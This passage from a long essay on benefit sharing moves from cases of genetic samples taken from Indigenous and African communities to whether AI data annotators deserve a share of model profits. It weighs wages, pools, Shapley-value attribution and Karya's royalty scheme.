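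Both cases ended in settlements, so no judge ruled on whether the companies owed the family anything, and other donors cannot rely on them as precedents. The estate's complaint was also that doctors had taken the cells without permission, which would be harder to argue for someone who had knowingly agreed to give a sample for nothing.

### Uses that donors did not expect

Donors may object to a study even if nobody makes money from it. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe with high rates of diabetes. Tribe members understood that the researchers would study diabetes. They later learned that scientists had also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai account of their origins. The tribe's lawsuit concerned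 400 samples that had allegedly contributed to 23 papers, articles and dissertations, according to Emerson and colleagues.

The written consent form was much broader than people remembered, mentioning the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 tribe members and returned the remaining blood. The tribe's main complaint was that it had no say in which questions researchers asked, which a royalty would not have addressed. It wanted a say partly because the answers would describe every Havasupai, including people who had never given blood.

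Research in the Pacific raises the same concern. *Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander populations in genomic research* (Ha, Shriner and colleagues, 2024) describes a gene variant strongly linked to higher body mass in Samoans and Native Hawaiians. Some scientists took it as support for the theory that long ocean voyages had favoured ancestors who stored fat easily. Critics say the theory overstates the role of genes in obesity among islanders and conflicts with their cultural history. What such theories imply about Samoans also affects those who never joined a study.

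Critics accused the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large British genetics centre, of planning to commercialise a gene chip it had developed with DNA from African donors. The chip reads many genetic variants at once. According to Mwaka, Bagenda and colleagues (2022), in *Benefit sharing in genomic and biobanking research in Uganda*, the critics alleged that the institute had neither proper legal agreements with its African partners nor the donors' consent. The institute denied wrongdoing, and Stellenbosch University in South Africa asked for its samples back. The African universities could refuse to send more samples, which gave them leverage that individual donors lacked.

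The San of southern Africa, whose knowledge of hoodia had led to an early benefit-sharing agreement, launched the San Code of Research Ethics in 2017. They were unhappy with a 2010 study that published the genomes of four San men without the approval of San leaders. The code asks researchers to show respect, honesty, fairness and care, and to submit their proposals to the San Council before they start. Researchers must also discuss possible benefits with the community, such as jobs as translators or research assistants. The council can publicly blacklist people who break the rules, but the code isn't law, so it works best on researchers who hope to work with the San again.

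San representatives and sex workers from Nairobi then helped draft the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings (2018). The European Commission made the code a reference document for research it funds, so applicants who ignore it can lose funding. Funders' rules like this protect communities that have no council of their own.

Emerson and colleagues propose going further by placing samples in a trust. Trustees, including at least one elected by the donors' community, would decide who could use the samples. Scientists who wanted to take samples abroad would have to justify doing so and pay a fee to support local laboratories. The trust would give donors some continuing control, and their community would gain better laboratories even if no product succeeded. When the proposal appeared, nobody had tested it or knew whether the fees would raise much money.

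### The Majengo cohort

The Nairobi sex workers came from Majengo, a slum where researchers from the universities of Nairobi and Manitoba had studied sexually transmitted infections since the mid-1980s. About 5 per cent of the women in the study stayed free of HIV, though some had been exposed to it hundreds of times. Their blood became one of the best leads in the search for a vaccine.

In 2000 the University of Nairobi and its partner, the University of Oxford, quarrelled. Kenyan scientists complained that Oxford had patented the process for developing a vaccine without acknowledging them. The agreement that ended the dispute made the institutions joint owners of future patents and divided the benefits equally between them. According to Andanda and Cook Lucas, scientists had earlier indicated that each institution would pay the women out of its proceeds, but the agreement did not mention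 this, and the women had no representatives in the negotiations.

The patent would have brought the women little anyway, because the vaccine failed in trials in 2004, but they did receive health care. Bandewar, Kimani and Lavery (2010), in *The origins of a research community in the Majengo observational cohort study*, valued this care at $1,088 or more a year for each woman, or more than $3 million a year for the roughly 3,000 women in the study. Women who left the study kept their access to the clinic's services, so they did not have to keep giving blood to see a doctor.

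The researchers had benefited too, publishing about 300 papers in 25 years. Bandewar and colleagues interviewed 28 of the women, all of whom were grateful. They valued doctors who did not insult them, the company of other women at the clinic's meetings and the chance to elect their own representatives. But they had hoped the study would help them leave sex work, and it had not. Some also thought 200 shillings (roughly $3) was too little for giving blood and wanted at least 500.

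These interviews probably make the study look better than it was. Project staff suggested the first interviewees, the conversations took place at the clinic, and one of the three authors worked on the project. The researchers did not find any of the few women who had left sex work or the study.

Some women lost their resistance to HIV after they took a break from sex work, apparently because their immune systems needed repeated exposure to the virus. This made their relationship with the researchers more awkward, because the women were of most interest to science while they stayed in a job that many wanted to leave. The researchers tried small loans and business training, but they couldn't secure lasting funds, and other work in the area paid too little to compete.

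The women also worried about the price of any vaccine. One told a Kenyan newspaper that people who could not afford treatment for minor infections would not be able to buy it. In 2017 some of them met the San and began to consider a code of their own. In GroundUp's *Nairobi sex workers want a research code of conduct*, a woman called Sophia said that poverty and lack of education had led the women into sex work and made them vulnerable.

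### The resulting product or a negotiated package

Ethicists disagree about what sponsors owe a poor community where they run a study. Under the older standard, called reasonable availability, sponsors must make any successful product available to that community at a price it can afford. Research ethics guidelines adopted weaker versions of this standard for participants. In 2000 the World Medical Association added a rule to its Declaration of Helsinki that every patient in a study should have access afterwards to the best treatment the study had identified. In 2008 the Association broadened this into a right to share any benefits of the study, but by 2013 it had removed that wording and narrowed the rule back to treatment after a trial.

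Reasonable availability ensures that sponsors don't test a drug on poor people and then sell it only to rich ones. But it offers nothing if the drug fails, and it doesn't suit research like the Majengo study, which observed people rather than testing a product. It also fixes the type of benefit but not the amount, so a drug for a disease that is rare in the district would satisfy the rule and help hardly anyone there.

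At a 2001 conference in Malawi, researchers and ethicists proposed an alternative called fair benefits. The community and the sponsor would negotiate a package, which could include the tested drug but might instead consist of a clinic, training for nurses or vaccines against other diseases. Dauda and Dierickx explain that the package should be larger when the research is riskier or more burdensome, and that the community can receive it even if the study fails.

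Critics object that people with little bargaining power will negotiate a poor benefits package. Suppose a company can save $5 million by testing a malaria drug in a poor district instead of at its next-best site, and the district would accept anything worth more than $200,000. If the company knows this, it may offer $250,000 and keep $4.75 million. If a neighbouring district would settle for $150,000, the first may have to lower its demands or lose the trial. In 2010, the philosophers Alex London and Kevin Zollman compared this to an auction. The communities compete by asking for less, so the neediest one is likely to win with the smallest package.

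The proposal had already addressed part of this problem by calling for an independent body to keep a public register of past agreements, so that a district could see what others had received for similar trials. If comparable districts had obtained $1.5 million, the company would find it hard to present $250,000 as a fair offer. The proposal also argued that a community knows its own needs, and that outsiders should not stop it from choosing a clinic over a drug.

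The register would help a district that accepted too little because it did not know the going rate. It would not help much if the district knew the rate but was desperate, or if every earlier community had also been poor and accepted little. A minimum that no community could bargain away would work better in those cases, although sponsors might then run fewer trials in poor districts.

Dauda and Dierickx describe a third approach, called maximin, which would require the sponsor to offer the most it could without losing its reason to hold the trial there. In the example, that would be just under $5 million, which would go towards the district's wider health care. This would largely remove the effect of weak bargaining power. But only the sponsor would know its true limit, and it would have a strong incentive to understate it.

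### What people in Kenya and Uganda thought was due

Interviews in Kenya suggest that practical help matters more to people than the debate over profits implies. For *Forms of benefit sharing in global health research*, Lairumbi, Parker and colleagues (2012) interviewed 52 people involved in health research there. The interviewees wanted participants to receive free or better medical care during the study, access to the treatment being tested, and compensation for time and travel. Some also suggested a school, a dispensary or a water point for the surrounding community, so that people who had not taken part could see that their lives had improved too.

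Many of the benefits interviewees listed, including laboratory equipment, training and jobs that keep Kenyan scientists in the country, would go to institutions. Interviewees argued that stronger institutions would eventually help everyone. They may have been right, but most of them worked for research bodies, ethics committees, funders or the government, and only 11 came from civil society or community groups. Research participants might have ranked a community benefit, such as a water point, above laboratory equipment.

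The Ugandan study has a similar bias, because in 2019 Mwaka and colleagues interviewed 15 researchers and 19 ethics committee members but no one as a donor. Money came up more often, perhaps because the subject was genetic samples that companies might use. Eighteen of the 34 stressed that income from commercial use should be shared fairly among local institutions, researchers, participants and communities. One researcher wanted consent forms to promise a reward if anything valuable came from a sample, while warning that nothing would in 90 per cent of cases.

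Twelve of the interviewees thought researchers and institutions in poorer countries were too weak to negotiate good terms for the transfer of samples. One said some local institutions signed whatever their foreign partners sent them. This supports the critics of fair benefits, because a village is unlikely to bargain well if a national university cannot.

### When sharing is a crime

South African law requires companies to share benefits from native plants such as rooibos, but section 60(4) of the National Health Act makes it an offence for people who donate tissue or blood to accept any financial or other reward beyond reimbursement of reasonable costs. In *Is benefit sharing with research participants lawful in South Africa?*, Thaldar and Shozi (2023) conclude that benefit-sharing agreements with sample donors are unenforceable and that everyone involved, including foreign researchers,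 could face prosecution.

Thaldar and Shozi read the Act as allowing a researcher to refund a donor's bus fare but not to promise the donor a royalty. The Act's aims also include equity and meeting international research standards, both of which could favour benefit sharing, but they argue that the words "financial or other reward" are too clear to allow an exception and that Parliament evidently wanted donation to be altruistic. They add that in a country with so many poor people, any reward could be an undue inducement.

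Donors may still benefit as members of the public. If research leads to a new treatment, a donor can use it like anyone else. By the same reasoning, a company could probably fund a clinic open to everyone in the area. The law therefore allows giving to society as a whole, as HUGO suggests, but rules out much of what Schroeder's definition calls for.

Elsewhere, uncertainty is often the main obstacle to promising payment. Kåre Berg, a geneticist on HUGO's committee, argued that universities could not afford to pay participants at the start of a project, and that there might never be a benefit to share. To get around this, advisers in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador proposed that anyone who wanted to study the population's genes should have to file a benefit-sharing plan. At first, the plan could be just an agreement in principle to return with details if a commercial opportunity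 arose. The community would then keep its claim even if the project had begun in a university.

Newfound Genomics, a company in the same province, pledged 1 per cent of its net profits to a charitable trust for the general population, according to the editorial *Genetic Benefit Sharing*. The trust would receive nothing in a year without a profit, and companies that look for new drugs can lose money for a decade or more. A share of revenue would provide money sooner, starting with the first licence fee, but the company would have to pay it while still making a loss.

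## Do the grounds for benefit sharing apply to annotators?

The case for giving annotators a share of what models earn rests on four premises:

1. Developers need what annotators supply.
2. The finished models bring large gains.
3. Developers owe a fair share of those gains to anyone who supplies an input they need.
4. An annotator's wage is less than a fair share.

If all four hold, developers owe annotators more than they pay now. A higher wage might meet that obligation as well as a royalty would.

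### Needed as a group

*Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a report on Egyptian platform workers, says that all machine learning relies, and increasingly so, on people to produce and check data. This claim is too strong for alignment training data, because developers can now get many labels from other models, though even the Skywork team still relied on some from people. The first premise is therefore more likely to hold for models already on sale than for future ones.

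A developer can need annotators as a group and still do without any one of them. Suppose 1,000 annotators together add $40 million to a model's value, and the added value grows with the square root of their number, because later labels teach the model less than earlier ones. In millions of dollars, n annotators then add:

$$V(n) = 40 \times \sqrt{\frac{n}{1000}}$$

Without one of the 1,000 annotators, the model would be worth about $20,000 less. For all 1,000, that adds up to $20 million, half of the $40 million the group added. In practice the developer would lose far less than $20,000, because it could usually hire a replacement. An annotator who bargains alone is negotiating over a tiny part of the value the group added.

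At least some developers have made real gains. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing for Anthropic's share offering, the company, which makes the Claude models, had raised $141 billion and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It had also committed about $800 billion to computing power, so much of what its customers pay will go to its computing suppliers.

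Sometimes the company that benefits from annotators' work has never dealt with them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, is an open collection of preference labels that other developers can use to train their own models. A claim against whoever commissioned the labels would not cover those developers, even if they earned the most from the labels.

### Why annotators and not electricians?

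Whether a model needs someone's contribution can't by itself settle how much that person should get. Training requires electricity and chips, yet hardly anyone thinks the electricians who wired the data centre or the people who made the chips should receive a share of the model's profits. If a model worth $100 million has five inputs it can't do without, each supplier could claim the full $100 million because the model would be worthless without them, and the claims would add up to $500 million.

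The third premise is more plausible if a "fair share" just means a fair price. Electricians can get a fair price through their wages, but so can annotators. Anyone who wants annotators to have a continuing share must find a relevant difference between them and electricians.

Annotators might have a claim to share in the benefits if the model keeps using their own views of what is safe or polite after they leave. Lasting use of their work isn't enough, since wiring also goes on working after the electrician leaves. Coyne gives reason to doubt that the model always uses annotators' own views. In what he calls the extension model of annotation, annotators try to answer as the developer's staff would, and the staff have no reason to defer to an answer they dislike. An annotator who applies a company rulebook in this way passes on the company's judgment.

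In Coyne's evidence model, developers consult annotators about something the developers may not know, such as whether a dose is dangerous or whether a joke would offend people in Cairo. That judgment does belong to the annotators. How a developer checks the work can indicate which model applies. If it marks labels against answers its own staff wrote, it probably wants annotators to reproduce its own opinion. The suggestion therefore suits specialists and people with local knowledge better than most routine raters. Even so, a consultant who writes a hospital's safety manual gets a single fee for expert judgment the hospital keeps using, and few people find that unfair.

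A recording or a label can also be copied, unlike an electrician's work. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*, an opinion article by two economics researchers in Bengaluru, describes a garment factory in Karur, India, where 60 of the 200 workers wear cameras. One of them irons clothes for six to eight hours a day with a camera on his forehead and earns about 10,000 rupees a month on top of his wages. His employer can sell the video to several companies and keep selling it for years. The writers accept that the extra income is valuable and that calling the arrangement exploitation ignores how few choices the workers have, but they object that the workers have no claim on later sales.

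Copying explains why later returns can be so much larger than the original payment, but it doesn't show who should receive them. Salaried programmers also write code that their employers can copy indefinitely, and most people would judge the programmers' pay by whether the salary was good.

The Karur videos might also train machines to do the workers' jobs. The man with the camera expects robots to assist people rather than replace them. If he is wrong, the 140 colleagues without cameras could lose their jobs too, as could people who iron shirts in factories that never filmed anyone. That risk is a good reason to help everyone the machines displace, perhaps through retraining or a public fund, but it doesn't give the 60 workers with cameras a stronger claim than the 140 without them.

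The threat of automation does raise a problem with relying on each worker's agreement. A worker who refuses to wear the camera gives up 10,000 rupees a month and probably saves nobody's job, because someone else will wear it. So each of the 200 workers might have good reason to say yes, even if all of them would prefer that nobody filmed the work.

### A certain wage and an uncertain profit

Defenders of the current arrangement reject the fourth premise. They argue that investors should keep the profit when a model succeeds because they can lose their whole investment if it fails, whereas annotators are paid either way.

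Suppose an annotator can choose between $15 an hour and $10 an hour plus a bonus of $60 for each hour worked if the model succeeds. With a one in ten chance of success, the second offer is worth $16 an hour on average, but nine times out of ten it pays $10. Someone with rent to pay could sensibly choose the $15, and if the model then succeeded, she would have no complaint about missing the bonus. Successful models also get most of the attention, which makes the people who worked on them look more underpaid than they were when they took the job.

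But annotators rarely get such a choice. The usual contract offers a fee in return for all rights, and many annotators don't know which company they are working for, so they can't judge a model's prospects. If the chance of success were one in two, the riskier offer would be worth $40 an hour on average. A developer that knows this can buy out the annotator's interest cheaply by telling her nothing. She also has little power to ask for more, because the developer can find another annotator more easily than she can find another source of income.

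Some annotators lose their pay when a client rejects their work or a red-team attack fails. They bear some of the risk but receive none of the profit. A steady income also doesn't rule out a stake in success, since many start-ups give their employees shares as well as a salary.

These replies show that an annotator's agreement to a wage doesn't make the wage fair, but not that she should have a royalty. With better information and more bargaining power, she might ask for $25 an hour and nothing else. Someone who believes developers owe only fair wages could accept the four premises, as long as a "fair share" can be a fair wage.

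### Data as labour

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* that companies should treat the data people produce online at least partly as work. They argued that treating this data as free distributes the gains unequally and gives users less reason to contribute. They expected resistance from the few dominant buyers that profit from free data, and hoped that competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" could counter it.

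Later versions define work broadly. Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI*, count as work any activity that produces digital records useful for generating capital, including clicking on a search result. They recommend sharing the revenue, but admit that a fair exchange is hard to determine. Kim and Vincent, in *Are We Horses?* (2026), ask whether people online are more like workers or like horses that leave manure behind. They call scrolling and clicking a "thin" form of labour, and argue that fair terms of use matter more than who owns the data. To get better terms, they suggest data unions, data strikes and rights to move or erase one's data.

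If every user were paid, each payment would be small. Miller's *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts* puts the number of daily internet users at about 5 billion. If Anthropic had divided its entire cash flow for the first half of 2026 among them, each would have received 78 cents. Most of them could gain more from bargaining over privacy or access.

One purpose of labour law is to address the weak bargaining position of people who sell their work. Platform users are also in a weak position, because a platform loses little when one user leaves. Similar protections might therefore help them, even though scrolling may not seem like work. Jonker (2025) explains in *Is Data Labor?* that people usually think of work as important and effortful, and so deserving of thanks and pay, and most data contributions don't fit that description.

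Annotators don't need this argument to show that they are workers, because they already work for pay and follow instructions. For them, treating data as labour supports what workers normally receive, which is wages, safe conditions and the right to bargain together. A share of profit is the usual return on capital. Some people propose treating data as capital and its suppliers as investors, but annotators who have sold all their rights in their data have no investment left. Treating data as labour would make the most difference to unpaid users who press a thumbs-up button. For paid annotators, it supports benefit sharing no more strongly than it supports the view that good wages and labour rights are enough.

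### The authors' settlement

Authors who unknowingly supplied training data did win a large payment. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement under which Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for more than 482,000 books (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Authors and publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books by then. Books are part of the bulk text a model first learns from, but annotators might still ask why writers got so much more than they did.

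The settlement payment was for piracy. Another judge had ruled earlier in the case that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites. The amount paid per book also didn't depend on how much Claude learned from it. So the settlement doesn't establish that people who contribute to a model deserve a share of its earnings.

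It does show the value of legal rights. The authors held copyright before Anthropic acquired their books, and they could sue as a group. Annotators usually assign their rights as they do the work, often under contracts that also rule out class actions, and the developer acquires the data lawfully.

Letting annotators keep their rights might not help them much. A developer could offer to buy the rights in the same contract, and a person who needs the job would probably sell them for little. A right that workers could not sign away would be stronger, though it might lead developers to hire in countries that don't grant it.

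### How annotation differs from plants and DNA

Biodiversity law was a response to people taking resources without paying for them. Annotators receive a wage, so the dispute is about whether they receive enough. In the HelpSteer3 project, two vendors hired the annotators and obtained their consent to train models on the results. One of the vendors, Translated, has systems to ensure that active annotators earn at least the local minimum wage, and it lets them appeal bad reviews. Those terms are better than many in the industry, and a critic who thinks the project still owes its annotators something can't argue that it took their work for free.

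Annotations also differ from a natural resource such as medicinal bark, which exists before any drug company wants it. A preference label exists only because a developer chose the question, produced the two answers and wrote the instructions, so the developer can fairly say that it helped to create the resource.

No state owns its citizens' annotations. Kenya has a sovereign right over its plants but not over the opinions of Kenyans, and few people would want a government to own what its citizens think. A state therefore can't bargain for annotators by withholding access to their opinions. Annotators can speak for themselves, though, and a government can still set a minimum wage.

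### Justice in exchange

Dauda and Dierickx connect justice in exchange with Aristotle's idea that people should receive a return, in money or in kind, proportional to the worth of what they give. This applies directly to annotators, because they take part in an exchange. But the return can be a wage. If $20 an hour is a fair price for a set of labels, a developer that pays it owes the annotators nothing more, even if it later profits from the labels.

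Developers usually deal only with individual speakers, so the contributing community has made no exchange. Quechua speakers also keep their standard of courtesy when a model learns it. Novelists and dictionary publishers already profit from shared languages without paying royalties to the speakers. Justice in exchange becomes relevant when the community acts together, for example when a language council recruits speakers and checks their recordings. The council is then a supplier, and it can reasonably ask for a return to the community as well as wages for those who took part.

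### Desert for contribution

Joan Kinyua, founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, argued in an interview with the AI Now Institute that talk of "human capital" makes data workers invisible, although their labour has powered AI. Her complaint draws on the idea of desert, that people deserve reward or recognition for what they contribute.

A claim based on desert is hard to turn into a share of profit. Two annotators may do equally careful work, but their vendor may assign one to a model that earns billions and the other to a model that the developer cancels. If desert depends on results, only the first annotator deserves a bonus, and only because of a lucky assignment. If it depends on effort and skill, both deserve the same amount, and an hourly wage is a reasonable way to pay it.

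Desert would also give other people a larger claim than annotators have. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying the people who created the training data for 64 language models would have cost between ten and 1,000 times as much as training the models. Most of those people wrote text for the web and received nothing from developers. If people should be paid according to what they contributed, they have a strong case for being paid before annotators are paid a second time.

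Recognition is easier to provide. Developers could publish how many people worked on a model and in which countries, and credit annotators who wanted to be named. Communities can deserve recognition too, especially when they have spent decades keeping alive a language that a company then advertises as a feature.

### Reciprocity

In clinical research, reciprocity means that sponsors still owe participants something after a trial ends, because researchers could not have learned anything without participants who accepted risk and inconvenience. Red-teamers are in a similar position. A tester who spends weeks getting a chatbot to describe child abuse makes it safer for millions of users, and may still have nightmares after the contract ends.

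Higher pay at the time is one response to risky work, as it is for divers and miners. But when miners develop lung disease years later, people generally expect the employer or an insurance scheme to pay for treatment, whatever the wage was. By the same reasoning, developers should pay for counselling after a red-team project ends, whatever they paid during it. This duty is close to ordinary compensation for workplace injury, so people who reject profit sharing can accept it. An annotator who compares harmless travel tips has a much weaker claim of this kind.

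Reciprocity is a stronger ground for sharing benefits with people who contribute without pay. If villagers volunteer to record stories because they want their language to survive, no wage has compensated them, so a developer that profits from the recordings owes them something in return. Free use of the finished speech tool would be an obvious way to repay them.

### Common heritage

International law treats the deep seabed and the moon as the common heritage of humankind, which no country may keep for itself. A preference label is a poor candidate for this status because an annotator produced it for a fee. Languages and stories are more plausible candidates, since no living person created them.

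But common heritage belongs to everyone. If Quechua were the heritage of all humanity, its speakers would have no better claim to the benefits than people in Norway, and any company could use the language freely. As with plants, free use would favour those best equipped to exploit the resource, which for language data means those with the most computing power.

Some scholars whom Dauda and Dierickx cite extend the idea of common heritage to technology, arguing that all technology builds on what earlier generations left us. That argument would support making AI models widely available, but it would apply equally to bicycles and antibiotics, and it would entitle annotators to no more than anyone else. People who want to protect a community's interest in its own language need a narrower idea, closer to the heritage of a particular people.

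### Brain recordings

A similar debate has begun over AI models that learn from recordings of brain activity. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* that no single person's recording can support such a model, but recordings from tens of thousands of people can together support a valuable product. Many of the recordings come from hospitals and publicly funded research, where participants thought they were helping science or improving care.

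The paper contrasts an economic view, which is about who should receive the money, with a dignity-based view, which concerns respect for the body and who should decide how companies use the data. It recommends against individual payment as the default because this could turn health histories into goods and pressure poor people to sell them. It favors returns to the communities and institutions behind the data, such as cheaper access for poorly funded clinics or shared research facilities.

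The worry about putting a price on the data applies less to annotators, who already sell their work and generally want more money for it. A preference label also reveals much less about a person than a brain scan does. Communities that contribute data are a closer comparison. Paying each speaker separately for recordings of a sacred song could divide a village and leave it with no influence over how a company used the song. A collective agreement could address both problems.

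Hanley and colleagues also ask whether duties to share benefits should attach to models as well as datasets. If a duty bound only the first company to use the data, that company could pass the model to another that owed nothing. But if the duty followed the model, a small firm that adapted it years later might owe money to people it could not identify. They do not resolve the question, which would arise in the same way for open collections of preference labels.

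### Is a better model a benefit in itself?

Developers often suggest that communities gain from contributing because the model will then serve them better. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Who benefits from "inclusion" in Generative AI?*, test this claim with an imaginary case based on their experience as AI researchers. Thuy, an activist who works to preserve Vietnamese culture, labels photographs of cultural objects so that a company's image generator will depict them accurately. The company pays her once and gives her no control over the data or the model.

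Thuy may have to pay to use the model she helped to improve. If she earned $60 for her labels and a subscription cost $20 a month, her earnings would buy three months' access. Other members of her community might lack a reliable internet connection or find the software hard to use.

She could also benefit indirectly if advertisers and textbook publishers used the model to produce better pictures of Vietnamese life. Dalal and colleagues doubt that this would help her much, because greater media visibility does not by itself bring a group money or political power. She could even lose work if a publisher that once paid Vietnamese advisers decided that the model had made them unnecessary. Other people could also use the more accurate images for impersonation or abuse.

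The case is invented, so it can't show how often any of this happens. Selling people a product they helped to make also isn't wrong in itself. Car workers buy cars, and nobody thinks the factory owes them one. A Vietnamese teacher who uses the improved model to illustrate a lesson benefits from it, even if she pays for it.

Unlike the car worker, Thuy took part partly because she wanted Vietnamese people to benefit, and the company recruited her with that prospect. If the company relied on her enthusiasm to get expert work for a small fee, it owes her community a reasonable chance of receiving those benefits, for example through free access for Vietnamese schools and museums. Paying her the full market rate would settle her claim as a worker, but it would not fulfil the promise to her community. Dalal and colleagues ask companies to tell participants who will be able to use the improved model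 and what the benefits depend on. Thuy would need to know this before deciding whether to help.

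## How large a share, for whom, and the schemes that pay one

A developer that agreed to share its gains with annotators would still have to decide how much each should get. If it paid them according to what they contributed, the amounts would depend on how it measured their contributions.

### Two measures of contribution

An annotator's leave-one-out value is the value that disappears when her data does:

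$$\text{LOO}_i = V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\})$$

N is the whole group, V gives the value that any group creates, and N∖{i} is the group without person i.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another measure in 1953. Imagine that the annotators join one at a time, and that each adds something to what the people before her created. Her Shapley value is the average of what she adds over every possible order of joining:

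$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

S is a set of people who might join before person i, and n is the size of the whole group. The fraction is the proportion of possible orders in which exactly the people in S join before person i.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi label the same questions, and a developer needs two opinions on each. Any two of them create a dataset worth $90, and one alone creates nothing. If Ana leaves, Ben and Chi still create $90, so her leave-one-out value is zero. The same is true of Ben and Chi, so the three values add up to zero even though the dataset is worth $90. Shapley's measure instead averages what each person adds over the six orders in which they could join. Whoever joins second adds $90, and the others add nothing. Each person is second in two of the six orders, so each gets 2/6 of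 $90, or $30.

Leave-one-out describes Ana's bargaining position, since the developer can do without her. The Shapley value is closer to what most people mean by a fair split, because the shares always add up to the total and people who contribute equally get equal shares. For the 1,000 annotators who together added $40 million to a model, leave-one-out gives about $20,000 each, while the Shapley value gives $40,000.

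But the formula divides the value only among the people on the list, and someone has to decide who is on it. The $90 dataset is worth nothing without the developer's model, which is itself worth nothing without chips.

| Who counts as a contributor | Each annotator | Developer | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators only | $30 | – | – |
| Annotators and developer | $15 | $45 | – |
| Annotators, developer and chip supplier | $9 | $31.50 | $31.50 |

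Each indispensable party added to the list gets a large share, while the annotators get less because any one of them is replaceable. Nothing in the formula justifies ending the list at the chip supplier, so people who disagree about whether annotators deserve more than electricians will also disagree about whom to include.

AI labels also reduce the annotators' share. Suppose a model would be worth $60 million with no preference labels, $95 million with human labels only, $92 million with AI labels only and $100 million with both. Leaving out the human labels would reduce the model's value by $8 million. Their Shapley value is $21.5 million, the average of the $35 million they add if they are added first and the $8 million they add if they are added after the AI labels. If the AI labels improved enough to produce a $99 million model on their own, the loss from leaving out the human labels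 would fall to $1 million and their Shapley value to $18 million, even though the annotators had worked just as well.

### Estimating contributions in large models

These examples assume that someone knows what every possible group would have created. To find out exactly, a developer would have to train a model on each combination of annotators. Twenty annotators form about a million combinations, and each additional annotator doubles the number.

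Researchers therefore use shortcuts called data attribution. One samples a few hundred orders of joining instead of trying them all. Another, influence functions, uses the mathematics of a finished model to predict how its answers would change if one training example had counted for slightly less. Researchers can check such predictions on small models by removing the data and training again, but a developer can't routinely do this on its biggest models because every check requires another training run. The predictions tend to be more accurate for large groups of examples than for single ones.

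One person's effect is harder to isolate because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Suppose this random variation has a standard deviation of half a percentage point on some test, and one annotator's labels raise the score by a hundredth of a point. Even to estimate her effect with a margin of error as large as the effect itself, the developer would have to train about 20,000 models with her labels and 20,000 without them. That would still not measure her effect on revenue.

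Estimating the contribution of a group is more realistic. A developer could remove all the labels supplied by Quechua speakers, refit the scoring model and measure how much worse it became at judging Quechua replies. Refitting a scoring model takes much less computing than retraining a chatbot, and the drop in performance might be large enough to distinguish from noise.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests basing an individual annotator's bonus on how consistent she is with herself, as a measure of her care rather than the value of her work. It treats the finished model's performance as too delayed and noisy a guide to one annotator's effort. Comparing her labels with an expert's is also unreliable, because two careful people can prefer different answers.

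They compare a bonus for reaching a fixed score with one that rises steadily with measured quality. Under both, the company does worse than it would if it could observe quality perfectly. Checking twice as many labels halves that shortfall under the steady bonus, while halving it under the fixed bonus takes nearly four times as many. Either bonus rewards Ana for reading carefully even if the developer later cancels the model, so it is really a better-designed wage.

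### Dividing a pool

A developer could avoid measuring contributions by putting money into a pool and dividing it under a simple rule. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion. One per cent of that is $810 million, which would be $81,000 each for 10,000 people or $810 each for a million.

What the share is taken from matters as much as how many people divide it. Companies raise money from share offerings only occasionally, and investors expect them to spend it on growth. One per cent of Anthropic's positive cash flow in the first half of 2026 would have been $39 million, or $3,900 each for 10,000 people and $39 each for a million.

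The $810 million would give each person $16,200 if it were split among 50,000 people, or $4,050 if it were split among 200,000. Nobody outside the company knows which headcount is closer to the true one, because the existing estimates cover the whole industry or all the main developers together.

Equal shares would also give someone who tried the work for an afternoon as much as someone who did it for three years. Dividing the pool by hours worked is fairer. If 200,000 people had worked an average of 100 hours each, the pool would pay $40.50 an hour. Someone who worked for four hours would get $162, and someone who worked for 3,000 hours would get $121,500.

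Other cases are harder. An annotator may have worked on a model that the developer never released, or had her labels rejected after the developer had seen them. Another may have contributed to an open collection of labels that the developer downloaded free. Paying them all by the hour is defensible if the pool is meant to reward effort, but not if it is meant to reward contributions to a successful product. If 100 million users who rate answers counted equally with annotators, each person would get about $8, and the pool would be of little use to those who did most of the work.

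Someone would also have to find the annotators. Vendors hold the records of who worked and for how long, and if a vendor closes, as Sama was doing in November 2026, there may be nobody left to confirm a claim. Writers claiming under the authors' settlement with Anthropic could point to a book with their name on it, but annotators would need pay slips or screenshots, which the most casually employed are least likely to have kept. A developer could solve this for future work by requiring vendors to give every annotator a record of hours by project, even if the client's name stayed secret until later.

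A pool that workers know about in advance may not make them much better off. If annotators expect $5 an hour from the pool, a vendor with plenty of applicants can offer $5 less in wages, which replaces certain pay with an uncertain payment. The pool would have to come on top of a decent minimum wage. If contributions were voluntary, the pool would also face the free-rider problem that has kept the Cali Fund for biodiversity nearly empty.

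### Karya's royalties

The Indian non-profit Karya pays people with low incomes to record speech and do other data work on their phones, and promises them the proceeds whenever someone buys the data again. Its co-founder describes the split in *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025). When a client such as Google pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. If Microsoft then buys the same dataset for $100, the workers get the whole $100. TIME, which visited Karya in 2023, reported that workers divide the resale money by the hours each person put in.

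So someone who had done 1 per cent of the work on a $100,000 dataset would earn $750 from the first sale and $1,000 from a second. One resale would more than double her income from the job, and if resales were common, royalties would by now exceed wages.

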